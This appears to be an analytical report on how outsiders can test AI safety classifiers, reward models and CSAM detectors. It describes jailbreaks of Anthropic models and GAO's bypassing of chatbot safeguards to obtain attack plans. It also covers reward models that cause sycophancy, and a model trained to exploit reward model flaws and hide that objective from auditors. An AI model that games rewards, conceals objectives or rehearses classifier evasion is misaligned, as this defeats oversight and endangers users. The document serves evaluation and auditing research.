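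Anthropic also gave sample tasks to outside firms, most of which tested the modified Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs got it to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt an approach that had worked on an earlier version of the safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. ALICE found that borderline requests were blocked inconsistently, but it could not complete any of the tasks.

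An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. The two results are compatible because the partner used attacks that Anthropic could have prepared for, while the institute's testers devised their own.

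Readers know about the bounties and the firms' tests from Anthropic's own summary, which leaves out whether participants may publish their findings. Without the transcripts, outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic was right to call the two successful tasks simple.

Verification programmes, by contrast, are for professionals who want to use the models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved users access to Opus 4.8 for security work that Fable 5 blocks, and its Life Sciences Verification Program offers several models with more permissive biology safeguards. Researchers who join do not get a better view of the classifiers applied to the public, because their own are set differently.

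### Government testers who need permission

The AI Security Institute had better terms than the bounty participants. Anthropic gave it the final version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the institute chose what to test. After its early success with single questions, it spent about two more days on longer tasks. It sometimes got the model to complete several harmful steps, but could not reliably get it to finish a long task. That fits the bounty results, because participants had to complete a whole task.

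Anthropic published the institute's findings, including the jailbreak, in the system card. The institute warned that the results were interim, came from a short testing period and were not comparable with those from its tests of other models' safeguards. It was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.

This access is voluntary, and it became uncertain in September 2026. Politico reported, and a British official confirmed to Bloomberg, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. An American official said the companies were American and the policy applied to every new frontier model. The news broke two days after Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were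 released, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover them.

The dispute seems to have been short. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Neither the companies nor the White House immediately commented.

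Without early access, the institute can still test a public model's classifiers after release, like any other customer. But by then attackers can use the model too, and the developer can no longer fix flaws before launch.

### Evaluators placed inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

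Embedded evaluators could in principle read a classifier's constitution, check its scores on real traffic and see which requests it missed, none of which outsiders can do. Whether they do this will depend on what they choose to study and what they are allowed to study. METR (2026) had earlier used non-public material to review part of Anthropic's February risk report, but that review covered the danger of AI automating research and development, not the accuracy of safety classifiers.

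The table compares the terms.

| Route | Who gets in | What they can reach | Who publishes | Are classifiers in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Participants in an open competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards; no API | Anthropic gives totals; participants' rights unstated | Yes |
| Private bounty | People who pass verification | Fable 5; no API | As above | Yes |
| Outside firms | Firms that Anthropic works with | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Anthropic summarises; firms' rights unstated | Yes |
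| Verification programmes | Approved professionals | Models with different safeguards | Not designed for testing | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government body, with the developer's consent | Final version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Anthropic quotes the institute's findings | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Access similar to an employee's | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Possible, but not guaranteed |
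| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations | Whatever the agreed scope covers | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay | Depends on the agreed scope |

None of these routes fully meets the definition of independent scrutiny, because the company can decide whom to admit. METR comes closest on publication, and the institute comes closest on freedom to choose its tests.

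### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by asking them for help with planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours each. Two produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months.

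Every chatbot's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but GAO got round them with common techniques. The safeguards therefore detected at least some of the harmful requests, but detection was not enough to stop a persistent user.

The results cannot be used to rank the companies. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of the two scenarios and labelled the results A to D instead of by name, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Even with the names, one scenario per chatbot would be too little for a comparison. Four successes in four tests also leave the success rate uncertain. A true rate of 47% would still produce four successes in a row about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

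The results also cannot show which safeguard failed. A refusal can come from the chatbot's own training, from a classifier that reads the prompt or from one that reads the answer, and an account suspension may come from a separate monitoring system. If 1% of harmful requests get past two safeguards that fail independently, each may miss 10%, or one may miss 1% while the other catches nothing. A tester who sees only the final answers cannot distinguish the two cases, although the company would need to fix different things in each.

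The tests also provide little evidence about Fable 5's new classifiers. GAO chose the chatbots using April usage figures, and Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the tests probably took place before its release. The classifiers' categories do not obviously include a physical attack on the electrical grid either.

To find which safeguard is weak, a tester needs to switch safeguards off one at a time or see each one's output. Anthropic could do this because it had the same model with the new classifiers (Fable 5) and without them (Mythos 5). On single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the harmless responses to these requests were due almost entirely to the chatbot's own training. The classifiers mattered much more on the browser benchmark. Mythos 5 achieved full control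 of the targeted code on more than half of the 41 flaws, whereas the classifiers flagged almost every run by Fable 5. An outsider with access only to Fable 5 could not have made either comparison.

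## Reward models kept inside the laboratory

The reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are used during training, and users never interact with them. Outsiders therefore cannot run even black-box tests on them, as they can with a chatbot's built-in classifiers by sending prompts and seeing which are blocked. They have to infer the reward models' faults from the finished chatbot.

### From pairs of answers to a score

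Developers usually start with pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask a rater to choose the better one. They then take a language model, adapt it to output a single number, and train it on these choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B) into the probability that a rater prefers answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. The reward model gives 2.0 to answer A, which sets out the risks, and 0.5 to answer B, which praises the plan. With a difference of 1.5, the formula gives an 82% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, training hardly changes the reward model. If the rater chooses B, the penalty is more than eight times as large (1.70 instead of 0.20), and training moves the two scores closer together.

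Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the model has no natural threshold, and scores from two reward models are not comparable. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on the same question and the same one-word answers. The average score ranged from about −30 for one model to +17 for another.

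Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a mild bias in the reward scores into a strong habit. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard theory, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(*β* × the difference in reward), where *β* sets how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. Suppose raters choose flattering answers over frank ones 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of one point. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will give the flattering one 73% of the time at *β* = 1 and 95% of the time at *β* = 3. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect formally.

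### Tracing a fault back from the chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company started to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines many reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users could see the flattery, but they could not separate the effects of the new signal from those of the changes to memory and training data in the same update.

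OpenAI took months to trace a stranger fault, in which ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. An outsider might have blamed the personality's instructions, which called for playful language. OpenAI, however, could compare answers to the same training task with and without goblins or similar creatures. It found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it.

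Without access to reward models, researchers may blame the wrong stage of training. Many have attributed sycophancy to human preferences, with some evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data Anthropic released, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models were on average about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them directly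 on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study shows that sycophancy can arise before preference training, but it does not rule out OpenAI's explanation that reward signals caused GPT-4o's behaviour.

### Which reward models are public

Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major company or non-profit laboratory had openly released a reward model, although Meta, Mistral and Google had all released language models. That changed in June 2025, when the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released several with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models. The developer Skywork and several academic groups have also published reward models, mostly built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

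RewardBench 2 also ranks models from Google and Anthropic, but only chat models prompted to act as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their scores don't measure the reward models that Google and Anthropic used to train these chat models.

Besides Anthropic's dataset, public preference data includes about 77,000 pairs from Skywork and a collection of about 850,000 called Unified Feedback. Researchers can train their own reward models on this data, but they cannot reconstruct the one behind a current chatbot, because its developer may have used other data, a different base model and several more reward signals.

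### Benchmarks for open reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first benchmark for reward models. It gives a reward model a prompt with a good answer and a bad one, and counts how often the good answer scores higher. The measure soon became less useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used in training.

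RewardBench 2 offers one right answer and three wrong ones, mostly to prompts that had never been published. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the first version, partly because guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. But scores on the two benchmarks also correlated less for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

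Malik and colleagues then tested whether the new benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform in use. When they used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 candidate answers, the scores correlated strongly with the quality of the picks (0.87, where 1 is perfect). The scores predicted training results much less well. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good chatbots, while some high-scoring reward models produced poor chatbots because the two were built from different base models. So even people who have a reward model's weights cannot tell how good a chatbot it will produce without knowing how the developer used it.

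### What open reward models prefer

Benchmarks show how often a reward model is right, but not which answers it scores highest. To find out, Christian and colleagues had each of ten models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took 128,000 to 256,000 scores per model. Collecting 256,000 scores at the free rate limit of OpenAI's moderation endpoint would take 51 days.

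Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. One scored "love" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest, and its low scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minorities, including "homosexuals".

The researchers also compared the models with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website for ranking things, people and ideas. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused the low rank, because such words often appear in answers that raters reject. They could not confirm this because developers had documented the training data poorly. The website's visitors were not a representative sample, and a score for a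 single word may not predict how the model scores a full answer that contains it.

A reward model gets some of its preferences from the language model it is built on. In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". They then trained reward models from both bases with the same data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more from the other collection. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method preserves more of the base model.

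A reward model's preference for "freedom" over "love" is hardly a safety failure, but the model could acquire a more harmful preference in the same way. A developer who checked only the raters' choices would miss it.

### How far this applies to frontier laboratories

Large developers also train their reward models on comparisons and build them from pretrained language models, so these reward models could have the same kinds of fault. OpenAI's goblin case shows that at least one unreleased reward signal rewarded something its developer had not intended. Using larger models is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. When the 2026 study compared the Llama and Gemma language models themselves, the difference between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters.

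The particular faults are much less likely to carry over. Llama and Gemma lean in opposite directions, so neither result predicts which way a reward model built on Claude would lean. A frontier laboratory may also have far more preference data, and one signal can offset another, as OpenAI's primary signal did until the company changed the mix of signals. An auditor can therefore use the open studies to decide what to look for in a private reward model, but they are not evidence that Anthropic's or Google's reward models give lower scores to words for minorities.

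### The search for a hidden objective

If outsiders can examine only the finished chatbot, it matters how well they can detect the effects of a flawed reward model. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams who were unaware of this training to investigate the model.

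*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films or include chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to give answers that fitted these biases, and finally not to reveal its objective when questioned. Concealing the objective was consistent with the objective itself, because one of the supposed biases was a strong penalty for answers that admit to flaws in the training process.

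*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Neither of these follow-up papers states what access each team had or how long it took, and four teams would be too few to measure the effect of access anyway. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would still be the one with the least access a quarter of the time. Three successes in four are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which describes a similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They had one team of auditors and ten models, so they could offer no statistical guarantees.

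Nobody can rerun such a game with the same people either, because they now know the answer. Others can, however, study a similar model, the open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B, because its developers published the weights and training data. They left five biases out of the reward stage, so the model had only been trained on text about them, but it learned to exploit those too. This suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

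The copy was harder to audit from outside than the original. Marks and colleagues got the original to disclose something about the biases in up to 11.4% of samples by taking it out of its role as an assistant, but the same techniques almost never worked on the copy. With access to the weights, the researchers found an internal feature that was active when the copy exploited a bias. They did not run a new auditing game, so they do not know whether the feature would have helped auditors who had not been told what to look for.

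AuditBench replaces human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search without remembering earlier attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%, and no tool that read or changed the model's internals did as well. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

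These results weaken the case that auditors always need a chatbot's internals. But the best black-box tools required control over the raw text sent to the model, which a chat window does not offer. The agent may also have made poor use of the internal tools, whose output was long and noisy. In both experiments the auditors examined a trained chatbot rather than a reward model, so they could not check which of two answers earned the higher reward, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

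### The case for keeping them private

OpenAI does not discuss whether outsiders should get access to the reward signals in its accounts of its two faults. The most likely objections to giving access are that a reward model is commercially valuable, that people would game it, and that it contains private data from raters and users.

The commercial objection has some merit. A reward model condenses many paid human judgements, and a competitor could use it to choose between answers or to label new training data. But Malik and colleagues found that its value for direct training is limited if the competitor's chatbot has a different base model. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself. The objection is also weaker for reward models that a developer has retired, such as the one behind the Nerdy personality.

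Gaming is a more serious worry for a guard model than for a reward model. Someone who finds text that a guard model wrongly passes can use it against a live product, but a user gains nothing from an answer that a reward model overrates. The risk from a reward model is greater if the developer also uses it to filter live answers. The hidden-objective experiment illustrates a less obvious danger. If a future chatbot's training data describes its reward model's flaws, the chatbot could learn to exploit them. In the replication, though, exploitation rose when the researchers went on to reward it, and a developer who knew about a published flaw could correct it before training.

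Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw preference data, especially if it includes conversations that ChatGPT users rated without expecting anyone to publish them. Developers can avoid some of this problem by asking users for permission first, and most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 came from people who had agreed to share them. The case for withholding the weights is weaker, although a model can memorise parts of its training data, and the case for withholding the scores is weaker still. A developer could keep the data and weights private and let approved researchers submit their own prompts and answers for scoring. They could then run RewardBench 2 or the one-word test on a private reward model, but this access would not be enough to find out where its preferences came from.

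## Detectors of child abuse images, whose test data cannot be shared

Because possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most of the world, auditors of a CSAM classifier cannot collect or create their own test images the way auditors of a moderation endpoint can collect or write test texts. Only a few bodies hold verified collections, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Anyone else auditing a classifier needs access to it and a lawful way to test it on images they may not see.

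### Known images and new ones

Platforms find copies of known abuse images by reducing each upload to a short code, or perceptual hash, and comparing it with the codes of images that reviewers have already verified. Near-identical images have similar codes. As OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains, matching can therefore recognise an image even after someone resizes or compresses it. A platform needs both the matching software and a list of codes, and some suppliers provide only one of them.

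To find newly made abuse images, which are not on any list of known images, platforms use classifiers that estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. ROOST says these classifiers are becoming more important partly because of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and AI-generated material, both of which produce new images.

Researchers can test matching software without illegal images, because a match depends on how alike two images look, not on what they show. A researcher could alter copies of a million ordinary photographs and count how many the software still matches to the originals. She could also compare the originals with one another to look for false matches. That would give her about 500 billion pairs, and she would need that many because even a very low error rate matters on a large platform. A platform that checks a million uploads a day against five million codes makes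 five trillion comparisons a day. If one comparison in ten billion gave a false match, the platform would have 500 false alarms a day, and her whole test would find only about 50.

An outside researcher's main obstacle would be getting the software. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) write in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, dominates the matching of known images. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, offers sublicences to eligible companies, but a university that only wants to measure PhotoDNA may not qualify. Meta has published the code of PDQ, its own matching software, so anyone can test it.

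The lists of codes are harder to check. If a reviewer adds a harmless family photograph by mistake, every platform that uses the list will flag copies of it. The code alone does not reveal the mistake, so only someone who may lawfully open the original can find it.

François and colleagues describe two kinds of classifier for new images. Some developers train one on verified abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which requires no abuse images for training. Outsiders could lawfully test the nudity detector on nude images of adults and the age estimator on ordinary portraits of people of all ages. If the nudity detector caught 95% of cases and the age estimator 90%, and their errors were independent, the combined tool would catch about 86%. Its real recall could be much lower, because such tools miss abuse images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity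 is not explicit. Customers usually cannot find out which kind of classifier a supplier sells.

### Could an academic evaluator qualify?

OpenAI's CSAM classifier, which looks for new images, is open only to vetted organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. These organisations send images through the API and receive scores, including one for whether the material may be AI-generated.

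A university could nominally meet that condition by installing Coop, ROOST's free moderation software, which handles both review and reporting. But OpenAI's moderation guide tells developers never to submit known CSAM, which rules out the most useful test, measuring recall, because a tester would have to submit images already known to be abusive. Read literally, the instruction would stop even NCMEC from running this test through the API unless OpenAI made an exception.

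An approved academic could still measure false positives with lawful images, such as holiday photographs, medical pictures and portraits of young-looking adults. If the classifier flagged none of 30,000 beach photographs, the rule of three would put its false positive rate on similar pictures below 0.01%. The academic could also compare the rates for children with different skin tones, if their families had agreed to the use of the photographs.

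She could estimate precision by working with a platform whose reviewers check each flag. Estimating recall this way would be impractical. If one upload in 100,000 shows abuse and the classifier catches 80% of these, it misses only two abuse images per million uploads, and reviewers would have to look through about 50 million unflagged images to find 100 of them. They could save time by checking only images that scored just below the threshold, but would then overlook any abuse image that the classifier scored close to zero.

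### The company's figures

OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier. According to ROOST, it is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card describes the model's architecture, categories and data. It also reports results for photographs and AI-generated images, and by age, race and sex. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases, which OpenAI used to train and test the classifier.

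The table lists OpenAI's comparison with its existing tool and the results from three early partners, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

| Result | Tester | What it measures | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% fewer images flagged, with about as many abusive ones found | OpenAI, on images uploaded by users | Precision relative to the existing tool | How many abusive images both tools miss |
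| 72% of high-confidence flags confirmed as new CSAM | fal, which hosts image-generating models | Precision at a high threshold | Recall |
| One in four flagged cases led to a ban | invideo AI, which makes a video generator | Enforcement decisions | How many of the other cases were false alarms |
| 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children detected | SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | Recall on one kind of material | False positives, and recall on photographs |

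OpenAI's figures are consistent. If a tool flags 48% fewer images but finds the same number of abusive ones, its precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. OpenAI likewise estimates that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse as before. But these figures give only the relative change, so precision could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%. In the first case, reviewers would still see 96 harmless images in every 100 flagged.

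The meaning of the comparison also depends on which existing tool OpenAI used. OpenAI has used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for new CSAM in uploads. If this was the tool it compared, the result also shows how OpenAI's classifier performed against an outside supplier's, but only on OpenAI's traffic and at the thresholds OpenAI chose.

Other platforms may not match fal's 72% precision, because precision falls where abuse images are rarer. On a small photography forum, most flags could be false alarms.

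ROOST reports that, according to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI had not yet tested it on video. A buyer can act on this without access to the classifier, for example by sending more images of very young children to human reviewers or using another tool for video.

Readers cannot check whether the test images are labelled correctly, resemble what people upload today, or include near-copies of training images, so they have to trust OpenAI and NCMEC. The card has a section on removing duplicates, but even without duplicates, training and test images from the same archive may share features that material from elsewhere lacks. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

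### The gap for images of Black children

Outsiders could hardly have obtained the card's most troubling result themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even if the test was small. The smallest sample that can give 61.3% is 31 images, of which the classifier would have caught 19. The 95% confidence interval would then run from 44% to 76%, which is below the lowest rate for any other group. However, this calculation treats the images as independent. The classifier may miss several photographs of one child in one room for the same reason, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the gap.

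If the gap is real, it may be because the training data include too few images of Black children, or because the images of them are darker or of lower quality. The remedy depends on how the classifier fails. If it gives these images lower scores but still ranks them above harmless ones, a lower threshold would catch many more of them but also cause more false alarms. If its scores don't separate them from harmless images, it needs better training. Someone with the scores for all the test images, including the harmless ones, could determine which problem it has.

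Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the size of the gap in live use depends on how closely the test set resembles real material. They also point out that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. A test based on skin tone might come closer to what the classifier responds to.

They nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, and want it to investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement. They expect similar gaps elsewhere, given the biases that researchers have found in text moderation and image filtering, but other developers of CSAM classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products treat Black children better or worse. One of the five authors, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch. That is a reason to discount the praise somewhat, but the article also gives prominence to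 the model card's worst result.

OpenAI's openness has put it at a disadvantage, since it is now the only provider that critics can criticise for a measured racial gap. In April, François and colleagues had described this problem as a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company publishes results because none wants to reveal imperfect ones before its competitors do. Companies probably also faced little competitive pressure to publish, since fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images existed in April. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API made up the overwhelming majority of the outside classifiers that platforms disclosed using.

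François and colleagues report that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they cannot evaluate them, and that the lack of technical information has halted several child-safety programmes in the EU. They reject the objection that publishing the tools' weaknesses helps offenders, arguing that secrecy alone is a poor defence.

### Tests by a body that may hold the images

François and colleagues propose that organisations such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation run closed evaluation servers. The organisation would keep a verified test set on a secure system, and developers would submit their classifiers for testing. Each developer would receive results broken down by type of content, demographic group and origin, in a standard format suitable for a model card. Neither developers nor outside researchers would have to possess any illegal images.

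A fairly small test could check OpenAI's racial gap. An evaluator needs about 54 abuse images per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 61.3% and 84.5%, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. Detecting a difference between 80% and 85% would take about 900 per group. Breaking the results down by age as well as race would multiply the total number of images needed, and even a large archive may have too few verified images for some combinations of age and race.

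The plan requires developers to let their classifiers run on someone else's computers. OpenAI offers its CSAM classifier only through the API, so it would have to give the custodian a copy or let the custodian send known abuse images to OpenAI's servers. A copy would be better for both independence and the children shown, because OpenAI would not see the test set and could not give it special treatment.

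Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a system, offered in collaboration with Thorn, that converts each image or video into a list of numbers called an embedding, permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. A custodian of test images could in principle share embeddings instead of the images. But each developer's classifier needs embeddings from its own conversion model, and someone would first have to establish that the embeddings cannot be turned back into recognisable images. Because Hive deletes the originals, it also cannot look at a disputed image later to find out why its classifier was wrong.

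Developers could also learn to do well on a closed test without seeing its images. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true recall of 80%, to a test with 500 abuse images. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 83% by luck. In practice the versions would share many errors, which would reduce this gain. But the company could also use each set of results to guide its next version. The custodian could limit the number of submissions and regularly replace some of the images, which would also keep the test up to date with new kinds of abuse material.

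Under the proposal, developers would receive the results for use in their model cards, so a company could withhold a poor result. The test would count as independent scrutiny only if the custodian published every result, or at least every result for a product on sale.

If NCMEC ran the test, it would be judging a classifier it had helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate. It would also have to keep the test images separate from those it had already given OpenAI. The Internet Watch Foundation could be a more independent judge of this classifier, and a test on its collection would show whether the results hold outside NCMEC's archive. According to ROOST, OpenAI itself calls for shared, independent benchmarks in the classifier's card. ROOST has begun its own research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and wants to work with OpenAI on it.

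## What an attacker gains from access to a classifier

Providers restrict access mainly because an attacker can use a classifier in much the same way as an honest tester, to find harmful content that it lets through. The attacker then uses that content against the platform or chatbot that the classifier protects, whereas the tester reports it.

The usual argument against publishing a chatbot's weights applies only partly to classifiers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users who download a chatbot can, with few resources, remove its trained refusals and switch off the models that monitor it. An attacker gains nothing by switching off a downloaded classifier, because the classifier that blocks him runs on someone else's computer. The downloaded copy is useful to him only for what he can learn from it about the classifier that blocks him.

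Publishing a classifier's weights is hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that developers cannot recall published weights or make sure that every copy gets safety updates. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a company that hosts its own model can change its filters, monitor use or withdraw access. A provider that restricts access to a classifier too much can also loosen those restrictions later.

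Attackers can exploit access to a classifier in five main ways. The table shows what each requires and what honest testers lose when a provider tries to prevent it.

| Route to misuse | Access it needs | Restriction that hinders it | What honest testers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved rehearsal | Many verdicts, with nobody watching | No downloads; monitoring, rate limits and bans | Enough attempts to find rare failures |
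| Use of internal gradients | The weights | No downloads | Efficient searches, and the means to trace errors to a cause |
| Practice on a similar open classifier | Someone else's downloadable model | None that one provider can impose | Open guard models, if every developer withheld them |
| Using the harm score as a target | Many numeric scores | Verdicts only; rate limits | Calibration, and tests of other thresholds |
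| Leakage of training data or policy | The weights, internal documents or many queries | Withholding all three, or keeping secrets out of the classifier | The means to tell a bad rule from a misapplied one |

### Rehearsal out of sight

Suppose that each attempt to get a harmful text past a classifier has a 0.1% chance of success, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is

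1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% after 1,000 attempts

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2% after 20 attempts

Suppose an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to write a text that gets past a classifier. With his own copy of the classifier, he can make those attempts in private and then send only a text that passed. If he has to use a monitored service that bans him after 20 attempts, he will probably fail.

The same ban stops an honest tester from learning much. If the classifier blocks all 20 of her attempts, its true failure rate could still be almost 14%, since a classifier with that failure rate would block all 20 about 5% of the time (0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05). She therefore cannot distinguish a classifier that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails more than 100 times as often.

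*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) gives a similar example for detectors of AI-generated video. Someone who can keep submitting altered copies of a fake will need, on average, 1,000 attempts to get past a detector that is 99.9% accurate.

Real attempts are not independent, because variations on one text tend to fail together. Suppose the classifier passes 1% of the variations on one text in ten and none of the variations on the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but an attacker with a single text has only about a 10% chance of success, even after 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who learns from each result should do better than one who guesses blindly.

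The example also assumes that a banned attacker stays banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, and one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In the example, an attacker needs only 50 accounts to get his 1,000 attempts back. The three companies were well funded and wanted Claude's answers, not gaps in its classifiers, so a lone attacker might find it harder to keep replacing banned accounts. But an honest tester can't open 50 accounts without breaking the provider's rules.

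### Services for testing malware

The best evidence that criminals benefit from testing their attacks in advance comes from antivirus software. From at least 2009 until 2016, a paid service called Scan4You told malware authors whether antivirus products would detect their work. Legitimate scanning services openly share uploaded files with antivirus companies, but Scan4You's operators promised not to share anything.

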